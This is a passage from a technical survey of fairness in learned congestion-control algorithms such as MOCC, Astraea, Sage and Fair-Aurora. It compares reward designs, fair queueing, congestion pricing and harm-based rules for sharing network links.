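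When an application arrives with new weights, MOCC starts with a reasonable policy and continues to train. Half of each update comes from the new weights and half from weights it has served before, to preserve performance on the earlier ones. In one test, MOCC adapted in 288 seconds, 14 times faster than Aurora, and lost less than 5% of its reward on the old application. Aurora's reward there fell from 916 to 156.

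MOCC largely solved the problem of having the wrong weights for an application. Across 100 sets of weights and ten network conditions, it generally earned higher rewards than a group of ten Aurora models trained for different weights. It streamed video at 4.4 Mbps, compared with 3.3 for Cubic, and on a video call it reduced the average delay between packets from Cubic's 7.9 milliseconds to 3.0.

### MOCC's neighbours

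MOCC's three goals all concern the sender's own performance. With the video-streaming weights, doubling the latency by filling a buffer of 1 BDP lowers the reward by 0.05, and gaining 6.25% of the link's capacity makes up for it. Since the latency term can't fall below zero, gaining 12.5% makes up for any delay. The reward is the same even if the sender takes that capacity from another user.

With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, doubling the latency lowers the objective by 0.4, which is four times what the sender gains from using the entire link. The sender therefore has a strong reason to keep the queue short, which helps everyone on the link, but only because the queue delays its own packets. The other senders lose this protection as soon as the user switches to a file transfer and changes the weights.

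Ma and colleagues tested MOCC on shared links. Three flows with the same weights divided a 12 Mbps link about equally. Whatever the weights, Jain's index was generally higher than for the other algorithms they tried. When two flows had different weights, the one with the larger throughput weight took more. Across a range of RTTs on a 20 Mbps link, the ratio between the flows' rates varied from 0.43 to 2.04. At 0.43, the flows split the link 30 to 70, which is a relative harm of 0.20 to the smaller flow if each could have filled the link alone. Ma and colleagues call this friendly because neither flow takes everything.

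MOCC competed more aggressively with Cubic when its weights favored throughput than it did with other settings. Ma and colleagues conclude that MOCC is about as friendly as other algorithms, but those include BBR and Aurora, which were the least friendly to Cubic in tests by Liao and colleagues.

It isn't clear why MOCC flows with equal weights share evenly. Aurora uses the same network measurements and also changes its rate by a percentage, but its flows shared links badly. Ma and colleagues argue that flows with a common form of objective must converge to stable rates, and cite a textbook on online convex optimisation. But such guarantees apply to particular rules for updating a rate, which a trained neural network doesn't follow. The tests between MOCC flows also used only 1 BDP buffers, and buffer size made a large difference to Orca's share of a link. The equal shares are encouraging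 but may not hold on other links. Xia and colleagues report no tests of their controller against competing flows.

MOCC also lets each application choose its own weights. A user who wants a larger share can set a larger throughput weight, much as a Vivace user can lower a loss penalty. Ma and colleagues left weights of zero out of training because the resulting controllers were "overaggressive on specific metrics" and suited no application. Yet in their file-transfer test, they set the throughput weight to 1 and the others to zero. The transfer finished 1.6% sooner than with Cubic. It ran between two machines connected by a switch, with random packet loss in place of background traffic, so there was no competing traffic for it to slow down.

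### A goal for everyone on the local network

*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Application-Specific TCP Congestion-Control* (Xing and Shahzad, 2025) presents ASC_RL, which does include other users. Each application can have any objective, such as high throughput, low latency or low jitter (variation in delay). A server in the house, office or data centre collects measurements from every application on the local network, trains a model for each one, and sends the models to the users' machines.

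The server first computes a score for each application:

S = α · min(C − gap, 0) + (1 − α) · (recent improvement in the application's own objective)

The gap is the largest difference between this application's average throughput and any other application's. C is the largest gap the network's manager will tolerate, and α sets how much fairness matters. The application's reward is +1 if S is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 otherwise. Very small changes in the application's own objective don't count.

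Suppose one application gets 1.5 Mbps, another gets 0.5 Mbps, and C is 0.2. The first part of the score is then −0.8α for both. The faster application can still earn a positive reward while its own results are improving quickly enough, but no application can improve forever. Once its results level off, the second part of the score drops to zero, and for any α above zero its reward is −1 as long as the gap exceeds C. The manager's choice of C therefore matters more in the long run than the choice of α.

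While results are still changing, the balance between fairness and the application's objective depends on units as well as on α. The formula adds a gap in throughput to a change in whatever the application measures. A 5-millisecond improvement counts as 5 if the unit is milliseconds and 0.005 if it is seconds, so an application could make fairness almost irrelevant to its reward for a time by using smaller units for its objective.

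Xing and Shahzad tested ASC_RL in simulation on three network layouts, all with 2 Mbps bottlenecks. Jain's fairness index was about 0.998 when every application minimised latency, 0.92 to 0.95 when they minimised jitter, and 0.88 to 0.95 when they maximised throughput. For two flows, 0.88 would mean one got about 2.2 times as much as the other. The lowest values came from the throughput objective, which most rewards applications for taking capacity from each other.

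In these fairness tests, all the applications had the same objective. Xing and Shahzad present serving different objectives on one network as the main advance of their design, but they didn't test whether a file transfer and a video call share the network fairly. They also didn't compare ASC_RL with MOCC, which had already served different objectives with one model.

ASC_RL makes somebody responsible for setting the weight on other users' results and provides the measurements needed to do so. This works because the server has throughput data for every application it manages. If the bottleneck is on a link that the house shares with the rest of the street, the gap doesn't include the neighbours' flows. The applications in the house could then share perfectly with each other while together taking most of the link's capacity.

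## Does putting other users into the reward work?

ASC_RL's server lowers an application's reward when its throughput differs too much from its neighbours'. In the late 1990s, David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center developed a more general way to account for other users while working on network routing. They rewarded each learning agent for the difference it made to the whole system. Researchers now call this a difference reward.

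### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

Let G be a score for the whole system, such as the total utility of all the senders on a link. Agent i's difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(with agent i) − G(without agent i)

The designer gets the second term by recalculating G with agent i's actions set to zero and everyone else's unchanged. Wolpert and Tumer (2011) give a short proof that this works in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*. The second term doesn't depend on agent i's actions, so any change in them changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount, and Dᵢ and G have the same gradient with respect to those actions.

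Suppose router X can send a packet through router A, which is idle, or through router B, which is handling a packet from router Y. The delay at A is 5. The delay at B is 2 if it handles one packet, and 4 per packet if it handles two.

| X's choice | X's delay | Y's delay | Total | Total minus the total without X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | 5 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Through B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The 6 in the last column is X's own delay of 4 plus the 2 that X adds to Y's delay. A router that minimises its own packet's delay picks B, while one that minimises the last column picks A, which is also better for the system.

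The same thing happens with the two uploads on a 10 Mbps link. In the earlier model, each extra unit of one sender's rate reduced the other's utility by 0.73. Neither sender's reward included that loss, so both settled at 6.3 Mbps. A difference reward includes it, so both slow down until the link is exactly full.

However, G in that model depends only on the combined rate, so it is the same for a split of 9 and 1 Mbps as for 5 and 5, and a difference reward gives neither sender a reason to move away from 9 and 1. If the designer wants equal shares, G has to be higher when the shares are equal. Suppose G is the sum of the logarithms of the two throughputs, and removing a sender means leaving out its term. At 9 and 1, the slow sender raises G by about 0.8 for each extra megabit per second it sends, even though this takes some capacity from the fast sender. Once the link is overloaded, the fast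 sender raises G by slowing down.

A designer could also reward every agent with G itself, which has the same gradient. Wolpert and Tumer object that an agent in a large system can hardly learn from this reward, because G changes mostly because of what the other agents do. Subtracting what G would be without the agent removes much of this noise.

Calculating a difference reward requires knowing every other agent's results, but not predicting how those agents would have behaved if the agent being rewarded had never existed.

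### The routing experiments

In *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, Wolpert, Tumer and Frank tested the idea by comparing three ways of routing packets on two small simulated networks. The first sent each packet along the path with the least delay for that packet, using full knowledge of the recent load on every router. The second used the same knowledge to optimise a difference reward. The third was a learner that had only local measurements and its past rewards, and estimated the reward for each option from the most similar past case.

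The study treated the full-knowledge difference reward as the optimum. Shortest-path routing was 12.5% (±3 points) worse than the optimum. The learner came 36% (±8 points) closer to the optimum than shortest-path routing did, although it had much less information about the network.

Every router had to help deliver these rewards. Each packet carried a running total in its header, and each router added the difference it had calculated. The destination added up the totals and sent the result back to the routers that had sent it traffic. An operator that owns all the routers could set this up, but a sender on the public Internet can't make routers it doesn't control do it.

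In their later paper, Wolpert and Tumer used networks of up to 18 routers and looked for Braess' paradox, in which a new road makes every journey slower. In their example, six drivers split evenly between two routes, and each has a cost of 83. After a shortcut is built between the routes, drivers switch to it until nobody can lower their own cost by switching, and all six then have a cost of 92.

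Shortest-path routing had the same problem. In eight tests on one small layout, adding a link raised the average cost per packet in six tests with shortest-path routing and in only one with the learner. Across all the networks, the cost per packet was up to 32% higher with shortest-path routing than with the learner.

In both papers, though, the learner had help. In the first, each router chose at random between the learner's path and the path from full-knowledge shortest-path routing. In the second, a full-knowledge version of the difference-reward algorithm made about half the decisions. When Wolpert and Tumer removed this help, the learner did about as well as shortest-path routing on one network and worse on a network with more choices. The reward favoured the right routes, but a simple learner couldn't find them on its own.

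### Equal shares from a sender's own measurements

Tessler and colleagues designed their reward for data centres, where flows can't communicate with each other for security reasons. A flow there doesn't know how many others share its link, so it can't calculate a difference reward or even tell whether the shares are equal. The reward that Tessler and colleagues chose instead needs only the flow's own rate and RTT, and is highest when

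(RTT / RTT when empty) × √rate = target

The square root lets one target work for any number of flows, whereas Vivace's designers had to choose a delay penalty for some maximum number of senders. Tessler and colleagues rely on earlier research on router buffers, which suggests that when N flows send in bursts and just fill a link, the RTT is about √N times its value on an empty network. If the link's capacity is R and every flow has an equal share, each rate is R/N. The left side is then √N × √(R/N) = √R, which doesn't depend on N. Raising the target makes the link fuller and the queue longer.

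A flow's reward increases if it slows down when above the target or speeds up when below it, which pushes flows on the same congested link towards equal rates.

Solving the equation for the rate gives (target / rise in RTT)². This contract between delay and rate has the same inverse-square form as the one in Google's Swift, so it should be just as sensitive to noise.

The equal shares also depend on all flows having the same relative rise in RTT, which is much less likely on the public Internet. Suppose a queue adds 40 milliseconds to the RTTs of two flows. An empty-network RTT of 20 milliseconds triples, while one of 200 milliseconds rises by a factor of only 1.2. Both flows reach the target when the flow with the longer RTT has (3/1.2)² = 6.25 times the rate of the other.

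A flow's reward doesn't measure what happens to other flows. Flows get equal shares because they all use the same formula, which the owner of a data centre can arrange. If a Cubic flow joined and kept the RTT at twice its previous level, this controller would aim for a quarter of its previous rate and leave the rest to Cubic. Tessler and colleagues, several of whom worked at Nvidia, also tested their controller on real network cards and reported that it was being turned into a product for large data centres.

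### Training competing flows together

Astraea's reward measures the other flows directly. During training, Liao and colleagues run several flows over one emulated link and give them all the same reward:

R = c₀ · throughput − c₁ · latency − c₂ · loss − c₃ · unfairness − c₄ · instability

Throughput here is the total for all flows as a fraction of the link's capacity, and latency and loss are based on averages over the flows. Instability measures how much each flow's throughput has varied recently. Unfairness is the standard deviation of the flows' recent average throughputs, divided by their total:

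unfairness = √(Σ(xᵢ − mean)² / n) / Σxᵢ

Liao and colleagues considered Jain's index but found that it hardly changes when the shares are nearly equal. If two flows go from a 50:50 split to 60:40, the index drops from 1 to 0.96, or 8% of its range. The same change raises the unfairness term from 0 to 0.10, or 20% of its range, so the controller can still increase its reward by evening out small differences.

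Someone still has to choose the coefficients, as in any weighted sum. Liao and colleagues searched for a set that worked across many networks, and report that Jain's index stayed high for fairness coefficients between 0.05 and 0.35.

Wolpert and Tumer expected a reward to be hard to learn from when every flow receives the same total. Liao and colleagues deal with the noise in this shared reward by training two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor sets the congestion window using only one flow's own measurements. The critic predicts future rewards from those measurements plus the number of flows, their lowest and highest throughputs, and the link's capacity and buffer size. Its predictions guide the actor toward actions that are likely to help the whole group. Only the actor is needed after training, so a deployed sender needs no information about the other flows.

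Liao and colleagues trained Astraea with two to five flows on links of 40 to 160 Mbps, with RTTs of 10 to 140 milliseconds and buffers of 0.1 to 16 BDP. They then examined the actor and found that it had learned to tolerate more delay when a flow has little bandwidth than when it has a lot. When two flows share a queue, the slow one speeds up and the fast one slows down until their rates are equal. Nobody wrote this rule, although it is close to the contracts in hand-written algorithms. Aurora couldn't have learned it because its inputs, unlike Astraea's, don't reveal the flow's own rate.

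In Liao and colleagues' tests, Astraea flows sharing a link had an average Jain's fairness index of 0.991. The index stayed above 0.95 on links of 20 to 200 Mbps with RTTs of 30 to 200 milliseconds, a wider range than in training, and remained high with many more flows than Astraea had trained with.

These figures are in some doubt because Mazilu and colleagues found that Astraea's published configuration files turn on fair queueing, in which the router keeps a separate queue for each flow and serves them in turn. This evens out the shares whatever the senders do. Mazilu and colleagues can't be certain that the published tests used this setting, but in their own tests, with one ordinary queue, Astraea was very good rather than exceptional.

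### Astraea and Sage in the Sussex tests

Astraea was the fairest of the learned controllers in these tests when its flows competed with each other on the kinds of links it had trained on. It also did well in some situations it hadn't trained on. When one long flow crossed three congested links and met a different short flow on each, the bandwidth split stayed close to proportional fairness, which is about 25 Mbps for the long flow and 75 Mbps for each short one.

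Astraea also shared bandwidth less evenly at link speeds outside its training range. When four flows with RTTs of 200 milliseconds started one after another, they quickly reached stable rates, but the first flow kept far more than its share. Even at 20 milliseconds, well within the training range, the flows didn't all end up with equal rates. So the fairness term's effect during training doesn't guarantee fairness on other networks.

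Sage learned from recordings of algorithms already in Linux, including Cubic, Vegas and BBRv2. Its reward also covered sharing fairly with Cubic, so its objective included Cubic users, unlike that of Astraea, which trained alongside copies of itself. Two Sage flows with equal RTTs shared a link evenly with buffers of 1 and 4 BDP. With a buffer of 0.2 BDP, which is outside Sage's training range, their shares were less even and varied a lot from run to run. Sage also had no recordings of flows with different RTTs, and in that setting it did no better than Cubic overall.

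Against Cubic, both controllers' behaviour depended heavily on buffer size:

| Tested flow | Buffer | Joining one Cubic flow | Joined by several Cubic flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astraea | 0.2 BDP | Fairly even, and usually takes no more than Cubic | At least 10 times the average Cubic flow |
| Astraea | 1 BDP | Gives way, almost completely at RTTs above 140 ms | Much closer to Cubic's rate |
| Astraea | 4 BDP | Gives way, almost completely at RTTs above 60 ms | Less than the average Cubic flow |
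| Sage | 0.2 BDP | Takes more than Cubic, with large variation | Between 1 and 100 times the average Cubic flow |
| Sage | 1 and 4 BDP | Gives most of the link to Cubic | More even, but more aggressive as more Cubic flows join |

Astraea gives up bandwidth to Cubic in deep buffers because its reward penalises delay. Cubic keeps filling the buffer, the delay rises, and Astraea responds by sending less. As with Orca, this effect mostly disappears with a buffer of 0.2 BDP. Mazilu and colleagues don't explain why Astraea then takes so much bandwidth from several Cubic flows when it shared fairly evenly with one. Cubic's frequent packet losses in the small buffer are a likely reason.

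Sage's results are more discouraging. Even within its training range, Sage eventually gave up nearly all its bandwidth to a single Cubic flow, including when it started with most of the link. Mazilu and colleagues suggest that it learned this behaviour from recordings of algorithms that respond to delay. They also suggest that it became more aggressive towards larger groups of Cubic flows because its training had included only two. Sage did not harm Cubic users in the two-flow tests with deeper buffers, but few people would choose a controller that nearly stops sending whenever another user uploads a file.

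Jury, a newer design, is meant to keep fairness on unfamiliar links. Its neural network receives only changes in relative RTT and loss, not throughput measurements. It outputs a range of possible rate changes, and a separate calculation picks one using an estimate of how much of the bottleneck the flow already occupies. Its designers report fair sharing far outside the training range. Mazilu and colleagues couldn't check this because the code isn't public.

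### Can a small change fix Aurora?

Astraea changed the reward, the inputs and the training at once, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. *Fair-Aurora* tried smaller changes to Aurora one at a time. It is a student project from May 2026 that used a simple simulator and trained each version with only one random seed, so its results are tentative.

The students changed the reward, the inputs or the weight on packet loss. They then put each modified agent on a link with one unmodified Aurora agent, and separately with one Cubic flow. *Fair-Aurora* reports these averages over 50 simulated runs:

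| Change to Aurora | Jain's index with unmodified Aurora | Throughput as a multiple of Cubic's | Harm to Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.901 | 9.5 | 0.24 |
| Moderate fairness penalty (λ = 2) | 0.876 | 13.0 | 0.33 |
| Strong fairness penalty (λ = 5) | 0.638 | not tested | not tested |
| Two extra inputs | 0.863 | 11.4 | 0.28 |
| Loss weight raised from 2,000 to 8,000 | 0.873 | 5.2 | 0.12 |

Two unmodified agents were slightly fairer than the moderate penalty, which the report describes as the fairest strategy. The index varied so much between runs that the gap between 0.901 and 0.876 could easily be chance. The comparison also slightly favours the unmodified agents, because they competed with copies of themselves while each modified agent faced an opponent unlike itself.

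The unmodified score of 0.901 is surprising, since Liao and colleagues found that one Aurora flow left the others with nothing. The students suggest that their agents learned to back off from congestion because up to 5% of packets were lost at random during training.

The fairness penalty also doesn't seem to measure fairness. The penalised reward is

r − λ · max(0, x − Ĉ/N)

where r is Aurora's original reward, x is the sender's throughput, N is the number of flows and Ĉ is an estimate of the link's capacity. But the sender estimates Ĉ by multiplying its own sending rate by the number of packets it sends per acknowledgement. If few packets are lost, this is simply its own rate. With two flows, the supposed fair share is then half of whatever the sender already has, and the penalty is about λx/2 whether it has 10% of the link or 90%.

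In effect, this penalty slightly reduces the reward for throughput. If the penalty uses the same units as Aurora's reward, λ = 2 lowers the weight on throughput from 10 to about 9, so the sender still gains by taking capacity from the other flow. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what a real penalty for exceeding a fair share would do.

The students attribute the collapse at λ = 5 to the modified agent's head start of 50 steps, during which it had the link to itself. They think the agent learned to speed up early, while there was no penalty, and then hold its position. This is possible, and other designers who reward restraint should check for it, but the students can't rule out bad luck from a single training run.

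Raising the loss weight gave the best results against Cubic. This makes sense because lost packets are one of the few signs of other users that a sender can observe. But the reward still counts only the sender's own losses, and with the loss weight at 8,000, the modified agent got 1.3 Mbps while the unmodified Aurora flow it competed with got 2.2 Mbps.

The multiples in the table make Aurora look more harmful to Cubic than it was. Unmodified Aurora got 3.03 Mbps and Cubic 0.32, but the harm to Cubic was only 0.24. Together these figures imply that Cubic would have got only about 0.4 or 0.5 Mbps alone on the link, probably because of random packet loss, so most of the gap between the two did not come from competition with Aurora.

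### Is missing information the real problem?

*Fair-Aurora* argues that missing information, rather than a bad reward, explains a significant part of the unfairness. As evidence, it points to the agent that received two extra inputs, an estimate of the number of competing flows and its own share of the link's capacity. The paper says this agent learned to cooperate without any reward for doing so.

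The main results don't support this. With the extra inputs, Jain's index was 0.863, lower than the 0.901 for two unmodified agents, and the advantage over Cubic grew from 9.5 to 11.4 times. The agent did slightly better in one test where flows joined and left, but this was a single simulated run. After one of four flows had left, for example, the index was 0.95, compared with 0.92 for unmodified agents.

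Another problem is that Aurora's reward rises with every extra packet per second, even if another user loses it, so an agent that learns it has 80% of the link gains no reason to give any of it up. This contradicts the students' argument that an agent that can see its share will stop taking more because the benefit of taking more shrinks once the queue is full.

It is more convincing to claim only that a sender can't even out the shares if it can't tell a large share from a small one, whatever its reward is. Astraea provides both that information and a reward for using it. Tessler and colleagues' experiments add a third requirement, that the training algorithm can learn from the reward. PPO failed to learn from a reward designed for equal shares, even though each flow could observe its own rate and RTT.

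### The cost of learning to live with TCP

Researchers faced the same question with Remy, which tunes its rules to a simulated network. In *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control* (2014), Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues tested how closely the designer's assumptions have to match the real network. They found that a learned protocol can tolerate wrong assumptions about link speeds, but that the designer needs to be precise about the number of senders. It is also important to model how aggressive the competing senders are, so a designer who expects TCP on the link needs to include it in training.

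That has a drawback, because the right behaviour depends on whether TCP is present. On a 10 Mbps link with an RTT of 40 milliseconds and a buffer of 4 BDP, a Cubic flow regularly fills the buffer, which raises the RTT to 200 milliseconds. A new controller can hold its half of the link only if it keeps sending at that delay. But if two such controllers share a link without Cubic, their tolerance for delay may lead them to maintain a long queue that neither needs.

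The Sussex results fit this trade-off. When four flows of the same kind shared a link, Sage and Astraea kept delays low, while Cubic and BBRv3 caused long queues. The same two that kept delays low also gave way to Cubic in deep buffers.

A controller could try to avoid the drawback by changing its behaviour only when it detects TCP. Copa, a hand-written algorithm that normally keeps delay low, has a separate competitive mode for this purpose. When Liao and colleagues ran three Copa flows with no other traffic, the flows adapted quickly but their rates were very unstable. Liao and colleagues suspect that Copa had mistakenly switched to its competitive mode.

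## Can rules outside the objective limit the damage?

Copa has to infer from its own measurements whether it is competing with TCP. The router at the bottleneck handles every flow's packets, so it can divide the capacity without any information about the senders' objectives.

### A separate queue for each flow

The best-known way to do this is fair queueing, which Demers, Keshav and Shenker described in 1989. The router uses the addresses in each packet's header to sort packets into a separate queue for each flow. It then serves the queues in turn, without favoring flows with large packets. If a flow has nothing waiting, the others use its turn.

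Suppose one of our two uploads sends at 12 Mbps and the other at 5 Mbps over the 10 Mbps link. With one shared queue, they get about 7.1 and 2.9 Mbps, and packets from both wait. With fair queueing, each gets 5 Mbps. Each of the slower sender's packets waits at most about 1.2 milliseconds, the time it takes to send one packet from the other flow. The faster sender's excess packets pile up in its own queue.

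Fair queueing removes the externality, because a sender that exceeds its share gains no throughput and delays only its own packets. That sender has a reason to slow down even if its objective leaves out other senders. Fair queueing would also protect Vivace from Cubic, whose packets would wait in a separate queue. Agarwal and colleagues note that their trade-offs don't apply under fair queueing, because senders no longer have to infer their fair share from delay or loss. But fair queueing can't fix a controller that does badly on its own objective, as Orca did when its sending rate collapsed after a jump in RTT.

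The drawback is that the router has to classify every packet and track many queues. A home router can do this in software, but it is harder for a large router carrying hundreds of thousands of flows at very high speed. Some versions save memory by assigning flows at random to a fixed number of queues. With 1,024 queues and 100 flows, a given flow has about a 9% chance of sharing its queue with another.

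Fair queueing also protects flows rather than people, so a viewer whose player opens three connections still gets 75% of the link when a neighbour has one. An Internet provider can prevent this on its own links by giving each customer one queue, but then the people in one house compete inside that queue. The protection also exists only where the operator of the bottleneck has installed it, because neither the sender nor the user who is losing capacity can turn it on.

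Thaker and colleagues suggest a coarser version, in which the network reserves part of the capacity for each class of compatible applications. A reserved class could give Google Meet a short queue and the full 1 Mbps it needs in their example. But a file transfer labeled as a video call would degrade service for every application in the class, so the operator would have to check which applications belong there.

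### Charging for congestion

A network can also leave the queue shared and charge senders for the congestion they cause. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan worked out how in *Rate Control for Communication Networks* (1998). Each sender decides how much it is willing to pay per second, w, and the network sets a price p per unit of data, which rises as links fill up. The sender then adjusts its rate x according to

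dx/dt = κ · (w − x · p)

where κ sets how quickly it reacts. The rate stops changing when x = w/p, so that the sender is paying exactly w. If two senders on a 10 Mbps link are willing to pay 1 and 3 cents per second, the price settles at 0.4 cents per megabit and they get 2.5 and 7.5 Mbps. Opening more connections doesn't help, because the sender pays for all of them.

The price per unit of traffic should equal the loss that one more unit causes other senders. In the earlier model of selfish senders, that loss is 1 − 1/n on a full link. A charge of at least 0.5 per unit would therefore stop two senders from overshooting, and a hundred senders would need a charge of at least 0.99. Such a charge plays the same role as Wolpert and Tumer's difference reward, which is used in training, but it also works on senders whose designers don't care about anyone else.

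Senders could still try to manipulate the price. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004) proved in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* that the resulting loss is at most a quarter of the best possible total utility, however many senders there are. In the earlier model without charges, a hundred senders lost 95%, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the two models value delay differently.

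TCP already behaves a little like this. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a contract, the relation between a congestion signal and a flow's rate, is equivalent to a demand curve in Kelly's theory, with delay or loss as the price. Vegas, whose rate is proportional to 1/delay, corresponds to a customer with a fixed w. But no one is actually charged, so a designer can raise w without paying more.

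Bob Briscoe went further in *Flow Rate Fairness: Dismantling a Religion* (2007), arguing that equal flow rates are the wrong goal because they don't account for how many flows a person has or how long each lasts. He proposed counting congestion volume, the amount of data a person sends multiplied by the level of congestion at the time.

Suppose two neighbours each send at 5 Mbps over a link that drops 1% of packets all evening. One uploads for 6 minutes and the other for 6 hours. Jain's index is 1 whenever both are sending, but the first neighbour's congestion volume is 18 megabits and the second's is 1,080. This criticism also applies to fair queueing and Astraea's unfairness penalty. Still, equal rates protect people from being starved of bandwidth at any given moment, and a router or a sender can aim for them without tracking how much each person has sent over time.

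Congestion charges are rare on the public Internet for practical reasons. Prices would have to change within fractions of a second, and most people prefer a predictable monthly fee. The congested link may belong to a company that has no agreement with the sender. It is also unclear who should pay for a video, since the streaming company sends the packets but the viewer asked for them. Internet providers would have to measure congestion, pass the charges on to each other and bill their customers. An operator that owns the whole network can avoid most of these problems by setting penalties inside the senders' objectives, as Vivace allows, but on the public Internet a user could change the penalty back.

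### No more harm than existing algorithms do

People could agree on which algorithms are acceptable even without help from the network. Ware and colleagues propose that a new algorithm should do no more harm to flows of an existing algorithm than those flows already do to each other.

They think equal sharing is too demanding for this purpose. Cubic isn't always fair to itself, and designers have used this to excuse new algorithms that are unfair to Cubic. Once everyone agrees that perfect fairness is unrealistic, there is no agreed limit on how unfair an algorithm may be. An equal-shares rule would also rule out a new algorithm that gets less than an equal share, although the shortfall hurts only the people who chose that algorithm.

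Another traditional rule is that new algorithms should imitate TCP. One version limits a flow's rate to

packet size / (RTT × √p)

where p is the fraction of packets lost. This is roughly what TCP Reno achieves, and it is very restrictive on fast links. With full-size packets and an RTT of 100 milliseconds, a flow could reach 1 Gbps only if it lost no more than one packet in about 70 million, or one every 14 minutes.

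A limit on harm leaves more room for improvement than a rule that new algorithms must imitate existing ones. Ware and colleagues imagine an Internet where every flow keeps exactly k packets in the queue. A new algorithm could keep fewer under a harm limit, but not under an imitation rule.

The Sussex measurements show how the harm rule could work. Suppose four Cubic flows share a 100 Mbps link equally, at 25 Mbps each, and then a fifth flow joins. The table assumes that the link stays full and that the ratios Mazilu and colleagues measured with a 0.2 BDP buffer apply here:

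| Fifth flow | Rate of each original flow | Throughput harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 20 Mbps | 0.20 |
| BBRv3, at 2 to 3 times the average Cubic flow | 14 to 17 Mbps | 0.33 to 0.43 |
| Astraea, at 10 times or more | 7 Mbps or less | 0.71 or more |
| Orca, at nearly 100 times | About 1 Mbps | About 0.96 |

Cubic sets the limit at 0.20, so the other three all fail. Vivace would pass because it takes no more than the average Cubic flow. Ware and colleagues leave open how much leeway to allow, which might determine whether BBRv3 passes.

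The limit depends on how existing flows treat each other. If it were based on the worst thing any algorithm does to another, the designer of a new algorithm could justify starving Cubic by pointing out that BBR sometimes does so. PCC's designers made a similar argument to defend its treatment of TCP.

### Which comparison sets the limit?

Flows that use the same algorithm can harm each other by different amounts, depending on what the applications are doing. Ware and colleagues consider three versions of the rule.

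The loosest rule allows a new flow to do as much harm as the worst existing use of the old algorithm. If one rare kind of traffic using the old algorithm starves other flows, the rule allows every flow using the new algorithm to do the same.

The strictest version compares flows of the same type, so a short flow using the new algorithm may do no more harm than a short flow using the old one. If the old algorithm gives large flows 75% of a link and short flows 25%, the new algorithm's short flows could never take more than 25%, and the old bias would become permanent.

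They prefer a symmetric version. It considers an old flow doing the new flow's job, and allows the new flow to harm an existing flow as much as the existing flow would either harm or be harmed by that old flow. In this example, new short flows could take up to 75% from large flows, because large flows already take that much from short flows.

All three versions carry over the existing algorithm's faults. If Cubic flows already fill each other's buffers, a new algorithm is allowed to fill them too, and people on video calls are no better off.

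All three versions also have to hold on every network and for every combination of applications. Nobody can test all of these cases, which is a serious problem for learned controllers. Astraea fails against four Cubic flows in the table above, but it might have passed a test against a single Cubic flow with the same small buffer.

Ware and colleagues also leave open whether anyone should enforce the limit, and how. A company that controls its own servers can deploy a new algorithm without asking anyone, as Google did with BBR. For the limit to work, such companies would have to run the tests before deployment and accept the results, or Internet providers would have to detect traffic from algorithms that fail and slow it down.

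### Declaring the objective in advance

Thaker and colleagues want designers to declare the utility their algorithm maximises, so that others can look for conflicts before anyone deploys it. If a declared utility is too aggressive, an Internet provider could require the application to use the nearest utility that is safe for more delay-sensitive applications.

They ask how much this compromise would cost the aggressive application but don't calculate it. Their own example gives an idea. For Google Meet to meet their safety bound, the file transfer would have to raise its delay sensitivity from 0.879 to about 1.65, and Skype from 1.245 to the same value. Solving the model's equilibrium equations again gives these results:

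| Application | Original throughput | Throughput with safe utilities |
|---|---|---|
| File transfer | 5.4 Mbps | 4.6 Mbps |
| Skype voice call | 4.4 Mbps | 4.6 Mbps |
| Google Meet | 0.17 Mbps | 0.7 Mbps |

The file transfer loses about 14% of its throughput, which seems modest. Google Meet gets four times its previous throughput, but still less than the 1 Mbps it needs. Its queueing delay falls from about 260 to 200 milliseconds, which is still twice what it can tolerate. A regulator who used this bound would therefore impose a real restriction without making the video call work.

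A designer could also declare a polite utility but deploy an aggressive one. Thaker and colleagues conjecture that a central authority could compute the expected equilibrium and watch for senders that depart from it, although they expect many technical difficulties. The authority would need to know every sender's declared utility and measure every flow's rate. An operator that can do this at the bottleneck might find it easier to install fair queueing.

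Two learned controllers trained on the same declared reward can behave very differently. Declaring the objective is most informative for an algorithm like Vivace, which evaluates its utility while it runs. A harm test can be applied to any algorithm, but only after the algorithm has been built and only under the conditions tested.

### Checking an algorithm's contract

A contract describes how an algorithm behaves once its rates settle, which places it between a declared objective and a full set of tests. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that designers pick the contract first and then write an algorithm to follow it.

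The choice of contract forces a trade-off between four properties. A steeper contract than Vegas's, such as Swift's, reduces congestion and works over a wider range of speeds, but it tolerates less noise and is less fair across several links. For example, if an algorithm can use delays between 0.5 and 100 milliseconds, a 200-fold range, Vegas can support rates from, say, 1 to 200 Mbps, while Swift can support 1 Mbps to 40 Gbps. So no algorithm could meet a rule that demanded the best result on all four properties.

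Contracts can also reveal faults in a trained neural network. Agarwal and colleagues queried Astraea's network with many combinations of capacity and delay, and recorded the delay at which it would leave its window unchanged. The results fell close to a straight line, on which all the low rates, from about 0.1 to 1 Mbps, correspond to almost the same delay. A tiny measurement error can therefore make a flow's estimate of its share badly wrong.

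They confirmed this by running four Astraea flows on a 10 Mbps link with a 30 ms RTT. Ordinary timing noise in the emulator was enough to starve some of the flows. Each flow's equal share was 2.5 Mbps, while the lowest equal share in Astraea's training was 8 Mbps. Liao and colleagues' tests, which also used faster links, had found almost perfect fairness.

Many algorithms have no contract to check. Agarwal and colleagues tried to run 17 algorithms from a public collection and got usable results from 13. Six of those had a contract. The other seven, including three versions of PCC and one controller produced by Remy, gave flows different rates even when they observed similar congestion. These results depend on the range of tests, though. Vivace had a consistent contract when the researchers used only the results from their 96 Mbps link.

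A rule requiring every algorithm to have a sound contract would catch some designs that starve their own flows. It wouldn't protect Cubic users from a new algorithm, because the analysis assumes that all flows run the same algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues hope to extend the analysis. They suggest that BBRv3 might do better to follow Reno's contract when it detects Reno flows than to leave some capacity free, which may not be enough.

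Designers would have to do most of this work, but outsiders can check it. An error in the Linux version of Vegas changed its contract on paths with short RTTs, and nobody noticed for 17 years.

### A rule against speeding up three times in a row

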